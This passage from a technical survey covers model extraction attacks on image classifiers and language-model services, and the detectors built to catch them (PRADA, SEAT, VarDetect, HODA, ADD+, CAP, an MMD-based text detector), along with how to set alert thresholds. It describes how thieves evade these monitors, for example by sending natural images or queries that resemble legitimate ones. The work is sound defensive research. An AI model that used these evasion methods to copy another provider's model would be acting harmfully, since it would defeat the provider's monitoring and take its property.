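Chen and colleagues connect the threshold to a formula from learning theory for how many sensitive queries the provider may answer honestly:

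N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the error rate that the provider will let a copy reach and δ is the probability that the estimate fails. For ε = 2 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, N is about 4,600. Yet in the experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, the semi-supervised thief had brought the error on handwritten digits down to 1.1 per cent with 1,000 answers. Formulas of this form give the number of examples that suffices to estimate a model's error, which sets no minimum on what a thief needs to learn. Zhao and colleagues consider current theory insufficient to quantify the limits of extraction, so a provider has to find its threshold by experiment.

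### Information cost and proof of work

Dziedzic and colleagues estimate how much each answer reveals about the training data, without using a copy of the model. Their measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a system's outputs disclose about individual records. The provider splits its training data into parts, 250 for the handwritten digits, and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. For every query, the teachers vote on the label. The estimate is low if almost all of them agree, because the answer then depends little on any one part of the data, and high if the vote is divided.

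The calculation starts from the probability that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

q = ½ Σ erfc((n* − n_i) / 2σ),

where n* is the winning label's number of votes, n_i is the number for another label i, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The sum runs over all the losing labels, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 150 to 100 gives a probability of 0.0002, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 0.24.

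The provider adds up the costs of a customer's queries, storing one number per customer, and compares the total with what it would expect from a legitimate customer after as many queries. It then makes the customer do extra computing for any excess. Before reading an answer, the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle, a scheme known as proof of work. It must find a string of characters to combine with the provider's challenge so that a scrambling function turns the two into an output beginning with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution in one step.

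| Who sends the queries | Answers | Information cost | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: honest customer | 10,000 | 2,576 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Digits: thief with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 5,301 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Digits: semi-supervised thief | 8,000 | 2,047 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10: honest customer | 9,000 | 25,147 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
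| CIFAR-10: thief with unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 29,584 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10: semi-supervised thief | 8,000 | 22,378 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The thief who sends unrelated photographs waits 290 times as long for the digit answers as without puzzles, and gets a copy hardly better than one the honest customer could have made. The semi-supervised thief gets the best copy and waits about as long as an honest customer. On CIFAR-10, this thief and the honest customer both have an information cost of 2.8 per answer, because they send the same kind of image and differ only in how they train afterwards. In these experiments, the information cost depended more on how unfamiliar the inputs were than on how good a copy the answers could produce.

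The puzzles mostly slow attackers who lack suitable inputs, and even for them 21,283 seconds is only about six hours on one computer. The puzzles have a larger effect on an attack with purely synthetic images, which took 20 million queries to copy the CIFAR-10 model. They raised its running time from about four days to 34 days.

Honest customers waited 14 and 23 per cent longer in these two tests. Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty so that a standard customer's time would at most double, and their standard customer sent images much like the training data. A clinic with a new type of scanner might send images on which the teachers disagree, and would then face delays like a thief's. Still, a slow answer does less harm than a suspended account. Kesarwani and colleagues also suggested that owners could price queries according to extraction status, which would similarly replace a single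 alert with a charge that rises gradually.

The cost calculation also makes the provider take longer to answer queries. For 64 queries, the time rose from 0.21 to 0.46 seconds for the digit classifier and from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds for a house-number classifier.

### Language models

Teacher models cannot vote in the same way on a page of free text, and training 250 language models on separate parts of the data would be far too expensive. The idea behind the information-gain method is easier to adapt to language models, because a provider could train a small one on a customer's exchanges and test what it had learned.

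*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports this measurement for simulated campaigns, with answers taken from existing datasets and logs instead of a live service. The researchers trained small models on the collected exchanges and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 mathematics prompts and nothing more from 900. The researchers concluded that it already had the skill and the examples only brought it out. A model that lacked the skill gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

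The same 1,000 exchanges can therefore give a thief all of the possible gain or less than half of it, depending on a starting model that the provider never sees. The training method matters too, as the benchmark by Liu and colleagues showed with four attacks that left identical logs. A provider could run several proxies and report a range, but it would have to choose which end should trigger an alert.

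By analogy with the ratio for trees, the status for one capability could be

Status = 100 × (A_after − A_before) / (A_provider − A_before),

where each A is an accuracy on a test of that capability, for the proxy after and before training and for the provider's own model. If the proxy rises from 30 to 45 per cent and the provider's model scores 90, the status is 15 / 60, or 25 per cent.

The provider would need a separate status for each capability it wants to protect because, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out, a distiller can use its whole query budget on one of them. If the provider averaged over ten equally weighted capabilities, a complete copy of one would produce a status of only 10 per cent.

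It is also uncertain which tests to use. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists abilities that the usual scores leave out. Developers typically judge a programming agent by the share of tasks it solves, but it also has to write tests, use tools sensibly and recover from failed attempts. A model that advises people in a high-risk field also has to know when to abstain or refer the case to someone else. A proxy that does well on a standard benchmark may have acquired few of these abilities, in which case a status based on the benchmark alone would overstate what the customer has taken.

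Training and testing a proxy for every account would take a lot of compute, so a provider might do it only for accounts already flagged by a metric that needs less. The result for a single account could still mislead. Accounts in the Moonshot relay averaged about 56 requests each, and a proxy trained on so few would probably show little unless the provider pooled the accounts first.

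## Metrics of how far the traffic departs from normal use

A provider can also evaluate the queries alone, using a traffic-shape score that measures how far they depart from legitimate traffic. This requires no proxy model and no guess about how the thief trains the copy, and some versions work without the owner's training data. But the score relies on extraction looking different from legitimate use.

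These metrics depend on the assumption that a thief's queries differ from normal use. In an experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues, an honest customer's ordinary digit images were enough to make a nearly complete copy of the model. That customer's traffic-shape score would be low, because the service exists to read such images. The low score is right for an honest customer, but a thief who sent the same images would get it too.

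Juuti and colleagues argued that extraction status, the metric of Kesarwani and colleagues, might raise many false alarms because a legitimate customer may explore a large part of the input range. They designed their own detector, PRADA, to ignore how much of the range a customer has covered.

### How PRADA scores a customer

PRADA examines the distances between one customer's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's images to be distributed in roughly the same way.

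A thief who makes synthetic images controls the distances between them. In an attack that Nicolas Papernot and others published in 2017, the thief makes each new image by raising or lowering each pixel of an earlier one by a tenth of the brightness range. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the distance between the two images is always about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. This repeated value forms a spike in the distribution of distances, which would be a smooth curve for honest traffic.

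The monitor takes five steps for each query:

1. It notes the class c that the model predicts for the query.
2. It measures the distance from the query to each stored query of that class. It adds the smallest of these distances, d_min, to a list D that covers all the customer's queries.
3. If d_min is above a limit T_c, it also stores the query in the growing set for class c. The limit is the mean minus the standard deviation of the d_min values in that set, and it never goes down.
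4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, it removes outliers, meaning values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
5. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the remaining distances and raises an alert if W is below the alert threshold, δ.

The growing set saves memory by leaving out queries that closely resemble stored ones. Suppose the set for the digit 7 has d_min values of 0, 9, 7 and 8 (the first image of a class counts as 0). Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is about 3.5, so T_c, their difference, is about 2.5. When the next 7 arrives, the monitor records its distance to the nearest stored neighbour, but stores the image only if that distance is greater than T_c. It would therefore store an image at a distance of 5 but not one at a distance of 2.

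The Shapiro-Wilk statistic measures how well a set of n values fits a normal distribution:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²,

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest value, x̄ is the mean, and the constants a_i come from the values that a sorted sample from a normal distribution would be expected to have. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. Juuti and colleagues tried two other tests of normality and chose this one because it separated honest traffic from attacks most clearly.

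The provider has to choose only δ and a distance measure. For images, Juuti and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between pixel values and suggested other measures for sound and malware files.

### PRADA on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on their classifiers for handwritten digits (from the MNIST collection) and German traffic signs (from GTSRB). They simulated 30 honest customers, each of whom sent 6,000 images. Some sent images from the model's own collection, some sent similar images from another source, such as Belgian traffic signs, and some sent random pixels. The researchers split each customer's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted each chunk with at least one alert as a false positive.

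The PRADA study tested four attacks. Tramèr's starts with random points and then searches for the boundaries between classes. Papernot's starts with real images and shifts them in small steps. The study introduced the other two: T-RND, a variant that takes larger steps in several directions, and Color, which was run only on traffic signs. The four columns on the right give the number of queries each attack had sent when PRADA raised an alert.

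| Model and threshold | Honest chunks with an alert | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

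The false-positive rates are per chunk, and each customer fills 120 chunks.

PRADA mostly detects a change in the attacker's method. The attacks other than Tramèr's send 100 real images of digits, or 430 of traffic signs, before switching to synthetic images. When PRADA caught these attacks, it did so within 40 queries of the switch on digits and within 120 on signs. On digits, the answers to the real images alone gave the copy most of the agreement that the full attack reached, so the alert came after most of the theft. On signs, the alert came earlier in the theft, when the copy had only about half the agreement it could have reached.

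Tramèr's attack changes method after 5,000 random points, which explains the long delay in detecting it. The delay does little harm because the attack never got beyond 6.3 per cent agreement on digits.

The traffic-sign results also depend heavily on the choice of δ. T-RND's larger steps produce distances that resemble those between real photographs of signs, so PRADA misses it at 0.87 and 0.90. At 0.94 PRADA detects it after 440 queries, but this threshold can also flag honest queries from a self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Photographs within a sequence are very similar and those from different sequences are not, so the distances fit a bell curve poorly. These sequences raised many false alarms at 0.94, which the 0.1 per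 cent in the table excludes.

A provider whose customers include car makers would therefore have to accept either the false alarms or the missed attack. Juuti and colleagues concede that providers may not be able to deploy PRADA reliably in every setting.

PRADA's memory use depends on the size of the images. For an honest customer with 6,000 queries, the monitor stored between 30 and 56 per cent of the images, which took 1.0 to 1.9 megabytes for digits and 28 to 30 megabytes for traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues considered this reasonable for a few hundred customers at a time. For a million customers sending traffic signs, the monitor would need about 30 terabytes.

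They also estimated that a thief who knew the algorithm and the value of δ would need between 300 and 1,000 per cent more queries to stay above the threshold, depending on the attack. Papernot's attack on the digit model would grow from 1,600 queries to 15,874, and T-RND from 1,600 to 6,364. These are lower bounds, because the researchers calculated the distances the thief would need without producing images that had them, and several attempts to produce such images failed.

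The extra queries may cost little. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) puts the price of about 120 million queries to an Amazon image service at $30,000. At that bulk rate, the 14,274 extra queries in Papernot's attack would cost less than four dollars. The increase matters more if the provider caps queries or the original attack was already large.

### Thieves who send ordinary images

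A thief with enough natural images never needs to switch to synthetic ones, so PRADA has no switch to detect. A few hundred natural images were enough for the digit model. Juuti and colleagues studied only attackers with few natural images. In Knockoff Nets, an attack Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and others published in 2019, the thief sends natural images from another collection and trains a copy on the answers.

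Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, argue that PRADA's assumption fails for this kind of attack because the distances between images from a single natural source also nearly fit a bell curve. They compared PRADA with their own detector, ADD+. The table gives the share of extraction that each detects when its threshold is set to flag 5 per cent of honest cases.

| Model under attack | Honest queries | Thief's queries | PRADA | ADD+ |
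|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | MNIST | pictures of clothing | 4% | 100% |
| Digits (MNIST) | all ten digits, another source | pictures of clothing | 0% | 98% |
| Digits (MNIST) | three digits only, another source | pictures of clothing | 75% | 94% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 4% | almost 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | three classes only, another source | CIFAR-100 | 80% | 97% |
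| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 95% |
| Flowers | flowers | indoor scenes | 82% | 100% |

A detector that raised alerts at random would catch 5 per cent, so in three of these rows PRADA does no better than chance. In the first three rows, the same thief sends the same pictures of clothing to the same model. PRADA's detection rate ranges from 0 to 75 per cent across those rows because the honest customers differ, which changes the threshold that flags 5 per cent of honest cases. A provider therefore can't rely on a published detection rate unless its own customers behave like the honest customers in the test.

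PRADA also raises no alert for random noise, because Juuti and colleagues counted customers who sent random pixels as honest. Noise is a poor way to steal most models. Yuan and colleagues used it to make a copy that classified only 12 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about the same as guessing, but their copy for handwritten digits reached 72 per cent.

Their main attack begins with noise and uses the partly trained copy to improve the images. It reached 92 per cent on the digits. PRADA detected none of the first 300,000 images, which the researchers attribute to distances too small for it to detect. A higher threshold might have caught some of them, as it did with T-RND on the traffic signs.

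Yuan and colleagues also found PRADA too slow to use. It took about 33 hours to process the 300,000 images, or 2.46 images a second, because it has to compare each new image with the stored images of the same class. A provider could run it in the background so that customers did not have to wait, but the alerts would then arrive hours late.

However, this attack would be hard to miss by other means, because it needs about 120 million queries for the digit model. An account capped at 10,000 queries a day would take almost 33 years to send that many. Knockoff Nets is more worrying for a provider that relies on PRADA, because the thief can use far fewer queries.

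### Near-duplicates, difficulty and distance from the training data

Later detectors use other differences between thieves and honest customers instead of the bell curve. SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang and others published in 2021, looks for pairs of very similar queries within an account. Zhao and colleagues describe its core as a similarity encoder, a network that turns each query into a representation that the monitor can compare with others. The designers train the encoder adversarially, on deliberately altered inputs. A thief who makes each synthetic image from an earlier one leaves many similar pairs, as would the self-driving car, but a thief who sends varied natural photographs may leave none.

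VarDetect, the detector in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code, and tracks how a customer's codes are distributed. In tests on a classifier for pictures of clothing, stolen copies reached 42 to 65 per cent accuracy, depending on the attack, with VarDetect running and no limit on queries. Without VarDetect, they reached 59 to 83 per cent with 100,000 queries.

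VarDetect was most useful against attacks that choose from a pool of natural images, where the copies reached 54 to 57 per cent with the defence and 79 to 83 per cent without it. Against one attack that alters images in small steps, the copy reached 63 per cent with the defence and 62 per cent from 10,000 queries without it, so the defence would have made little difference to a thief with a modest budget.

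*HODA* (2021) measures how hard the queries are to classify. A series of sub-classifiers gives each query a degree of hardness, and the monitor compares the hardness histogram of a customer's queries with that of normal traffic. For a sign classifier, a photograph of a kitchen is probably harder to classify than a clear photograph of a stop sign. *HODA* reports a high detection rate for Knockoff Nets and two attacks with synthetic images after only 100 queries, and a large improvement over PRADA and VarDetect.

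ADD+ compares a customer's latest queries, usually 16 or 32 of them, with the model's training data. For each class, the monitor takes the model's internal representations of the queries and computes their mean μ_a and covariance Σ_a, which describes how they spread. It compares these with the mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r of the training examples:

d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½),

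where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the representation were a single number, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A feature with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and of 8 and 2 in the customer's queries, would give 3² + 1² = 10. The score is the average of d_c over the classes that occur among the queries, weighted by the number of queries in each.

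ADD+ compares queries class by class, so a customer who asks about only three digits does not look suspicious for leaving out the other seven. Before scoring, it also moves each representation towards the centres of the classes it resembles, so that a new background or a lower resolution affects the score less. On CIFAR-100, this adjustment reduced missed extraction from more than 30 per cent to below 5 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

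The monitor stores representations instead of images, so a window of 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes, and the check adds less than five milliseconds to each answer. Unlike PRADA, ADD+ needs statistics from the training data, which an owner would have to share with a separate host.

Mei and colleagues still have to assume that honest queries resemble the training data more closely than a thief's do. They argue that someone with plenty of suitable data would not need to steal the model, but inputs are often much easier to get than correct answers. The semi-supervised thief in the experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues sent the same kind of images as an honest customer, so no detector that looks only at the images could have told the two apart. The argument is weaker still for language models, since anyone can collect millions of real prompts and a distiller lacks only the answers.

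### Traffic-shape scores for text

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested several of these ideas on text. They paired queries from four families of attack with honest queries, 14 pairs in all. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text drawn from Wikipedia. A sentence encoder turned each query into a list of numbers so detectors designed for images could measure distances between texts.

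Nupur Kulkarni, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic proposed CAP, a defence for language models, in 2026. It tracks how much of the representation space a customer's queries have covered and distorts the answers accordingly, much as B4B does for encoders. Liu, Guo and Dong report that CAP reduced the accuracy of thieves' copies from 86–94 per cent to 51–53 per cent, while legitimate users still got 79–88 per cent accuracy. CAP was not designed to raise alerts, so they used its coverage measure alone as a score. That measure is closer to an extraction status than to a traffic-shape score.

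The table compares the designers' own results with the results on text, where Liu, Guo and Dong kept each detector's original scoring as far as possible. The third-column figures for SEAT and CAP are also as Liu, Guo and Dong report them.

| Detector | What it measures | Result in its designers' tests | Honest text traffic flagged | Text extraction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | fit of distances to a bell curve | 0 to 0.6% of honest 50-query chunks flagged; most attacks caught after 120 to 5,560 queries | 51.6% of streams | 49.0% of streams |
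| SEAT | pairs of similar queries | under 0.05% of honest accounts flagged | 14.3% of accounts | 15.0% of accounts |
| VarDetect | distribution of compressed queries | copies held to 42 to 65% accuracy on pictures of clothing | not tested | not tested |
| HODA | how hard queries are to classify | high detection rate after 100 queries | not tested | not tested |
| ADD+ | distance from the training data | 94 to 100% of extraction detected with 5% of honest cases flagged; windows of 16 or 32 queries | not tested | not tested |
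| CAP | coverage of the representation space | copies held to 51 to 53% accuracy by distorting answers | 1.9% | 21.4% |

An alert is informative only if extraction triggers it more often than honest use does. On text, PRADA flagged honest customers slightly more often than thieves, and SEAT flagged both about equally often, so neither would have helped a provider detect theft. CAP's coverage measure flagged thieves more often than honest customers, but it missed almost four-fifths of the extraction.

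Liu, Guo and Dong then adapted the scores to text. They scored windows of 1,500 queries and set the thresholds from honest traffic alone. The adapted PRADA flagged 77.8 per cent of windows that consisted entirely of extraction queries and 7.3 per cent of honest windows. CAP flagged 95.4 and 16.8 per cent, and SEAT flagged 100 and 13.6 per cent. When only 5 per cent of the queries in a window came from a thief, the three detection rates fell to between 19 and 32 per cent. The researchers' own detector, which compares each window with past honest traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, flagged 59 per cent of these diluted windows and 0.3 per cent of honest ones.

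Much of the improvement came from raising alerts when the score departed from normal in either direction. SEAT's designers expected a thief's queries to be unusually similar to each other, but in some of the text attacks they were unusually varied. Averaged over windows with different shares of extraction, alerting on both raised SEAT's detection rate from 34 to 78 per cent and its false-positive rate per window from 7 to 13 per cent. CAP's detection rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent and PRADA's by 30 percentage points. A provider can't always know in advance how extraction will differ from normal use, but checking for more kinds of difference also raises more false alerts about honest customers.

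These tests used existing datasets of questions, reviews and chats as normal traffic, and a live service may receive a wider mixture. The campaigns of 2026 would also have been hard to detect with such scores. In the Moonshot relay, ordinary users wrote the prompts, and the average account sent too few for PRADA to begin scoring, let alone to fill a window of 1,500.

Zhipu's traffic may have been easier to recognise, because a text-cleaning job probably repeats a few instructions thousands of times. A count of similar pairs of queries would be high, but it would also be high for a retailer that sends every customer message with the same instruction to sort it by topic.

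## Setting the alert threshold

To turn scores into alerts, the provider must choose an alert threshold, τ. It can derive τ from the harm it wants to prevent or from the scores of its legitimate customers. The first method needs an extraction status, because a traffic-shape score does not indicate how good a copy the customer could make. The second method works with any extraction metric.

### Starting from harm

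Kesarwani and colleagues leave the threshold to the model's owner and give no rule for choosing it. An owner could proceed in three steps:

1. Decide how good a copy is tolerable, for example one that sorts 80 per cent of emails correctly.
2. Find the extraction status, s, that corresponds to this quality. The owner stages several extractions, trains a copy at regular points in each, and notes the lowest status at which any copy reaches the limit.
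3. Subtract the most that the status can rise before the next check, Δ. The threshold is τ = s − Δ.

The subtraction is necessary because a customer just below τ raises no alert and can then gain up to Δ before the next check. In the earlier email example, a copy with 80 per cent accuracy had a status of 35. If a customer can gain at most 10 points between checks, τ should be 25.

Δ has to be based on the steepest rise in any staged attack. When Kesarwani and colleagues simulated path-finding attacks, a single attacker's status reached 28 per cent after 1,000 queries, an average of 2.8 points per 100 queries. An attacker who gains most of those points early would overshoot a threshold based on that average. If Δ is as large as s, no positive threshold is low enough. A logistic regression with 20 features can be copied completely with 21 queries, so if checks happen every 100 queries, an attacker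 can have a status of zero at one check and a complete copy by the next.

The second step depends on how the staged thief trains the copy. In experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, a semi-supervised thief needed only 100 answers to train a good digit classifier. An owner who had staged only conventional training would have set s far too high for this thief.

A harm-based threshold also doesn't account for honest customers, who can reach a high status through ordinary use. The owner should count the accounts already above τ before switching on the alerts.

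### Starting from legitimate traffic

The provider can control the false alarm rate directly by scoring many past windows of legitimate traffic and setting the alert threshold τ at a high percentile of those scores. If τ is the 95th percentile, about 5 per cent of future legitimate windows should trigger an alert, provided that they resemble the past ones. This method requires no examples of attacks, so it cannot estimate the detection rate, which depends on how far the scores of extraction and legitimate use overlap.

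Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold of their text detector this way. After a sentence encoder has turned the queries into lists of numbers, the detector compares the incoming window X with a batch Y of past legitimate queries, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(X, Y) = Σ k(x_i, x_j) / m(m − 1) + Σ k(y_i, y_j) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ k(x_i, y_j) / mn.

Here m and n are the numbers of queries in X and Y, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two queries get further apart. The first two sums exclude comparisons of a query with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between queries in the window and queries in the batch.

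If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If all three are 0.40, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. A window full of questions from one template might have an average similarity of 0.60 within itself and 0.45 with the batch, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.90 = 0.10. Unusually varied queries also raise the result. Averages of 0.30 within the window and 0.33 with the batch give 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.66 = 0.04. The detector therefore doesn't depend on a guess about whether a thief's queries will be more alike or more varied than normal.

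To set the threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of batches from a pool of legitimate queries, computed the MMD of each pair and took the 95th percentile. They compared each incoming window of 1,500 queries with 20 legitimate batches of the same size, averaged the 20 results, and raised an alert if the average exceeded the threshold.

This detector was tested on the same 14 pairs of attack and legitimate query sources as the others. The table shows the share of windows flagged and lists two of the pairs separately to show the range.

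| Extraction queries in the window | Average of 14 pairs | Templated prompts among reading-comprehension questions | Wikipedia-based queries among yes-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 100% | 51.3% |
| 25%, 50% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate averaged over the five shares of extraction queries is 90.5 per cent. This average is high partly because the researchers included three shares that were easy to detect. The 5 per cent row is more relevant to a provider that expects extraction queries to be a small part of mixed traffic, and detection in that row ranges from complete to almost none.

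Window size matters most when extraction queries make up a small share of the traffic. On five of the pairs, when 5 per cent of queries were extraction, the detector flagged 74.4 per cent of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2 per cent of 100-query windows. A 100-query window with that share contains five extraction queries, too few to stand out from chance variation. Windows containing only extraction queries remained easy to detect at every size tested, so a provider can use small windows for single accounts but needs large ones for traffic that mixes many customers.

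Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5 per cent extraction from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent on the same five pairs, and raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 1.6 per cent of windows. The choice of sentence encoder mattered about as much. Across five encoders and all 14 pairs, detection at 5 per cent extraction ranged from 52.0 to 72.1 per cent and false positives from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

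The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows about the detector and picks queries that resemble legitimate ones. In the one setting they tried, a film-review classifier, this reduced detection at 5 per cent extraction from 84 to 70 per cent. It also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4 to 67.4 per cent, and the detector still flagged every window with at least 10 per cent extraction.

### Why the 95th percentile flagged 0.3 per cent

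A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5 per cent of legitimate windows, yet this one flagged 0.3 per cent. The threshold came from single comparisons between two batches, but each incoming window's score is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than a single comparison does.

Some of the variation in a single comparison comes from the legitimate batch, which may happen to contain odd queries. Over 20 batches, such accidents largely cancel out. The variation that comes from the incoming window remains, because all 20 comparisons use the same window. Suppose that the scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and that a third of their variance comes from the incoming window. The standard deviation of an average over L batches is then

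σ × √(1/3 + 2/(3L)),

or 0.61σ for L = 20. The 95th percentile of single comparisons lies 1.64σ above the mean, which is 2.7 of these smaller standard deviations. A normally distributed score exceeds that level about 0.3 per cent of the time. The one-third is an assumption chosen to match the result, but it shows that averaging can account for a gap of this size.

The researchers' measurements support this explanation. When they compared each window with a single batch, the detector flagged 5.3 per cent of legitimate windows, close to the expected 5 per cent. With 5, 10 and 20 batches, it flagged 0.3, 1.1 and 0.3 per cent. Averaging over 20 batches instead of using one also improved detection at 5 per cent extraction slightly, from 56.4 to 60.9 per cent.

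A provider that copies this method should therefore not assume that a 95th-percentile threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate. To flag a chosen share of legitimate windows, it should score past legitimate windows the same way it will score new ones, including the averaging, and set the threshold at the matching percentile of those averages.

### Random samples and single customers

Liu, Guo and Dong built their legitimate windows by drawing queries at random from public datasets, such as film reviews, news articles and medical questions people had asked chatbots. For each pair, the reference pool came from the same dataset as the legitimate windows. A random sample of 1,500 queries resembles the pool it comes from, so one would expect a low false-positive rate.

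The test did not score the queries of a single honest customer with one narrow task against everyone else's traffic. If a provider used all its past traffic as the reference and a cinema chain sent 1,500 film reviews to be sorted into positive and negative, the reviews would resemble one another and differ from most of the reference, so their MMD would be high. The detector flagged most windows in which a tenth of the queries came from a different source, so it would probably flag one in which nearly all of them did. The 0.3 per cent rate therefore applies to randomly mixed windows, and the rate for honest accounts could be much higher.

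Real traffic is also spread very unevenly across customers. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of language-model services in production, found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 per cent of the requests. If a provider cuts such traffic into windows of equal size, about 90 per cent of the windows come from those 29 clients. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of all windows could flag none of theirs and half of everyone else's. To control the flag rate per account, the provider has to give each account equal weight, for example by drawing one window from each.

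### Separate thresholds for different customers

A provider can reduce false alarms like the cinema chain's by grouping customers by use, such as text classification, programming or general chat, and setting a threshold for each group. It would then compare the cinema chain with other customers who classify text. Similarly, PRADA needed a different δ for traffic signs than for digits.

There is good evidence that customers differ enough to justify setting alert thresholds by reference group. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent over a year to a platform hosting thousands of language models. Most users sent few requests to a small number of models, while a few sent very many to a wide range. Typical prompt and answer lengths also varied widely between users. The researchers suggest that the heavy users who query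 many models may be automated applications, proxy services or programs that route requests between models. A provider would have to decide which of these count as legitimate before putting them in a reference group.

Splitting customers into types leaves fewer past windows from which to set each type's threshold. A thief can also register as the type with the most lenient threshold, so the provider should check that an account's queries fit its declared purpose.

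For large customers, the provider could instead compare each account with its own history. *ServeGen* reports that the top clients were stable in everything except their request rate, though its illustration covers only four clients over 48 hours. Nixon and colleagues show a heavy user who kept to a few models for most of a month and then briefly tried many others. This method might flag that change. New accounts have no history, however, and an account that has been extracting a model since its first day would look consistent.

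### How many legitimate scores a threshold needs

The number of past scores limits how low a false-positive rate the provider can set. Statisticians express this through the conformal p-value, which ranks a new score S among n past legitimate scores C_1 to C_n:

p = (1 + number of past scores ≥ S) / (n + 1).

The provider raises an alert if p is no greater than the target rate, α. If past and new legitimate windows are interchangeable, the probability that a legitimate window triggers an alert is at most α. With n past scores, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is above all the past ones. A target of 0.1 per cent therefore requires at least 999 past scores, because with fewer the rule can never raise an alert.

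Some methods avoid this limit by adding a random number to the ranking. With 99 past scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which goes to any window that scores above them all. A randomised version replaces this with a random value between 0 and 0.01, so one in ten such windows falls below 0.001. The false alarm rate is right on average, but chance decides which of these windows lead the provider to accuse a customer. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show that randomisation removes the limit but not the uncertainty from a small sample, and conclude that it generally cannot replace a larger sample.

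Even 999 past scores leave considerable uncertainty about the real false-positive rate, because the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of scores and the provider has only one. With a target of 0.1 per cent and 999 scores, the rule flags only a window that scores above every past one. The real rate will exceed 0.3 per cent, three times the target, if all 999 past scores fall below the level that 0.3 per cent of legitimate windows exceed. The chance of that is 0.997^999, or about 5 per cent. Larger samples reduce the uncertainty slowly. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that with 1,600 scores and a target of 1 per cent, the real rate may well exceed 1.5 per cent.

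The provider should then test the threshold on legitimate cases that were not used to set it. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of no alarm in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so a test with no alarms gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on r of about 3/n.

| Target rate | Past scores needed to set it | New cases without an alarm needed to confirm it | Queries to set it, with 1,500 per window |
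|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 60 | 28,500 |
| 1% | 99 | about 300 | 148,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 15 million |

A large language-model provider can easily collect these numbers for mixed windows. A specialised service with 300 customers can't set a rate of 0.1 per cent per account, however many queries each customer sends.

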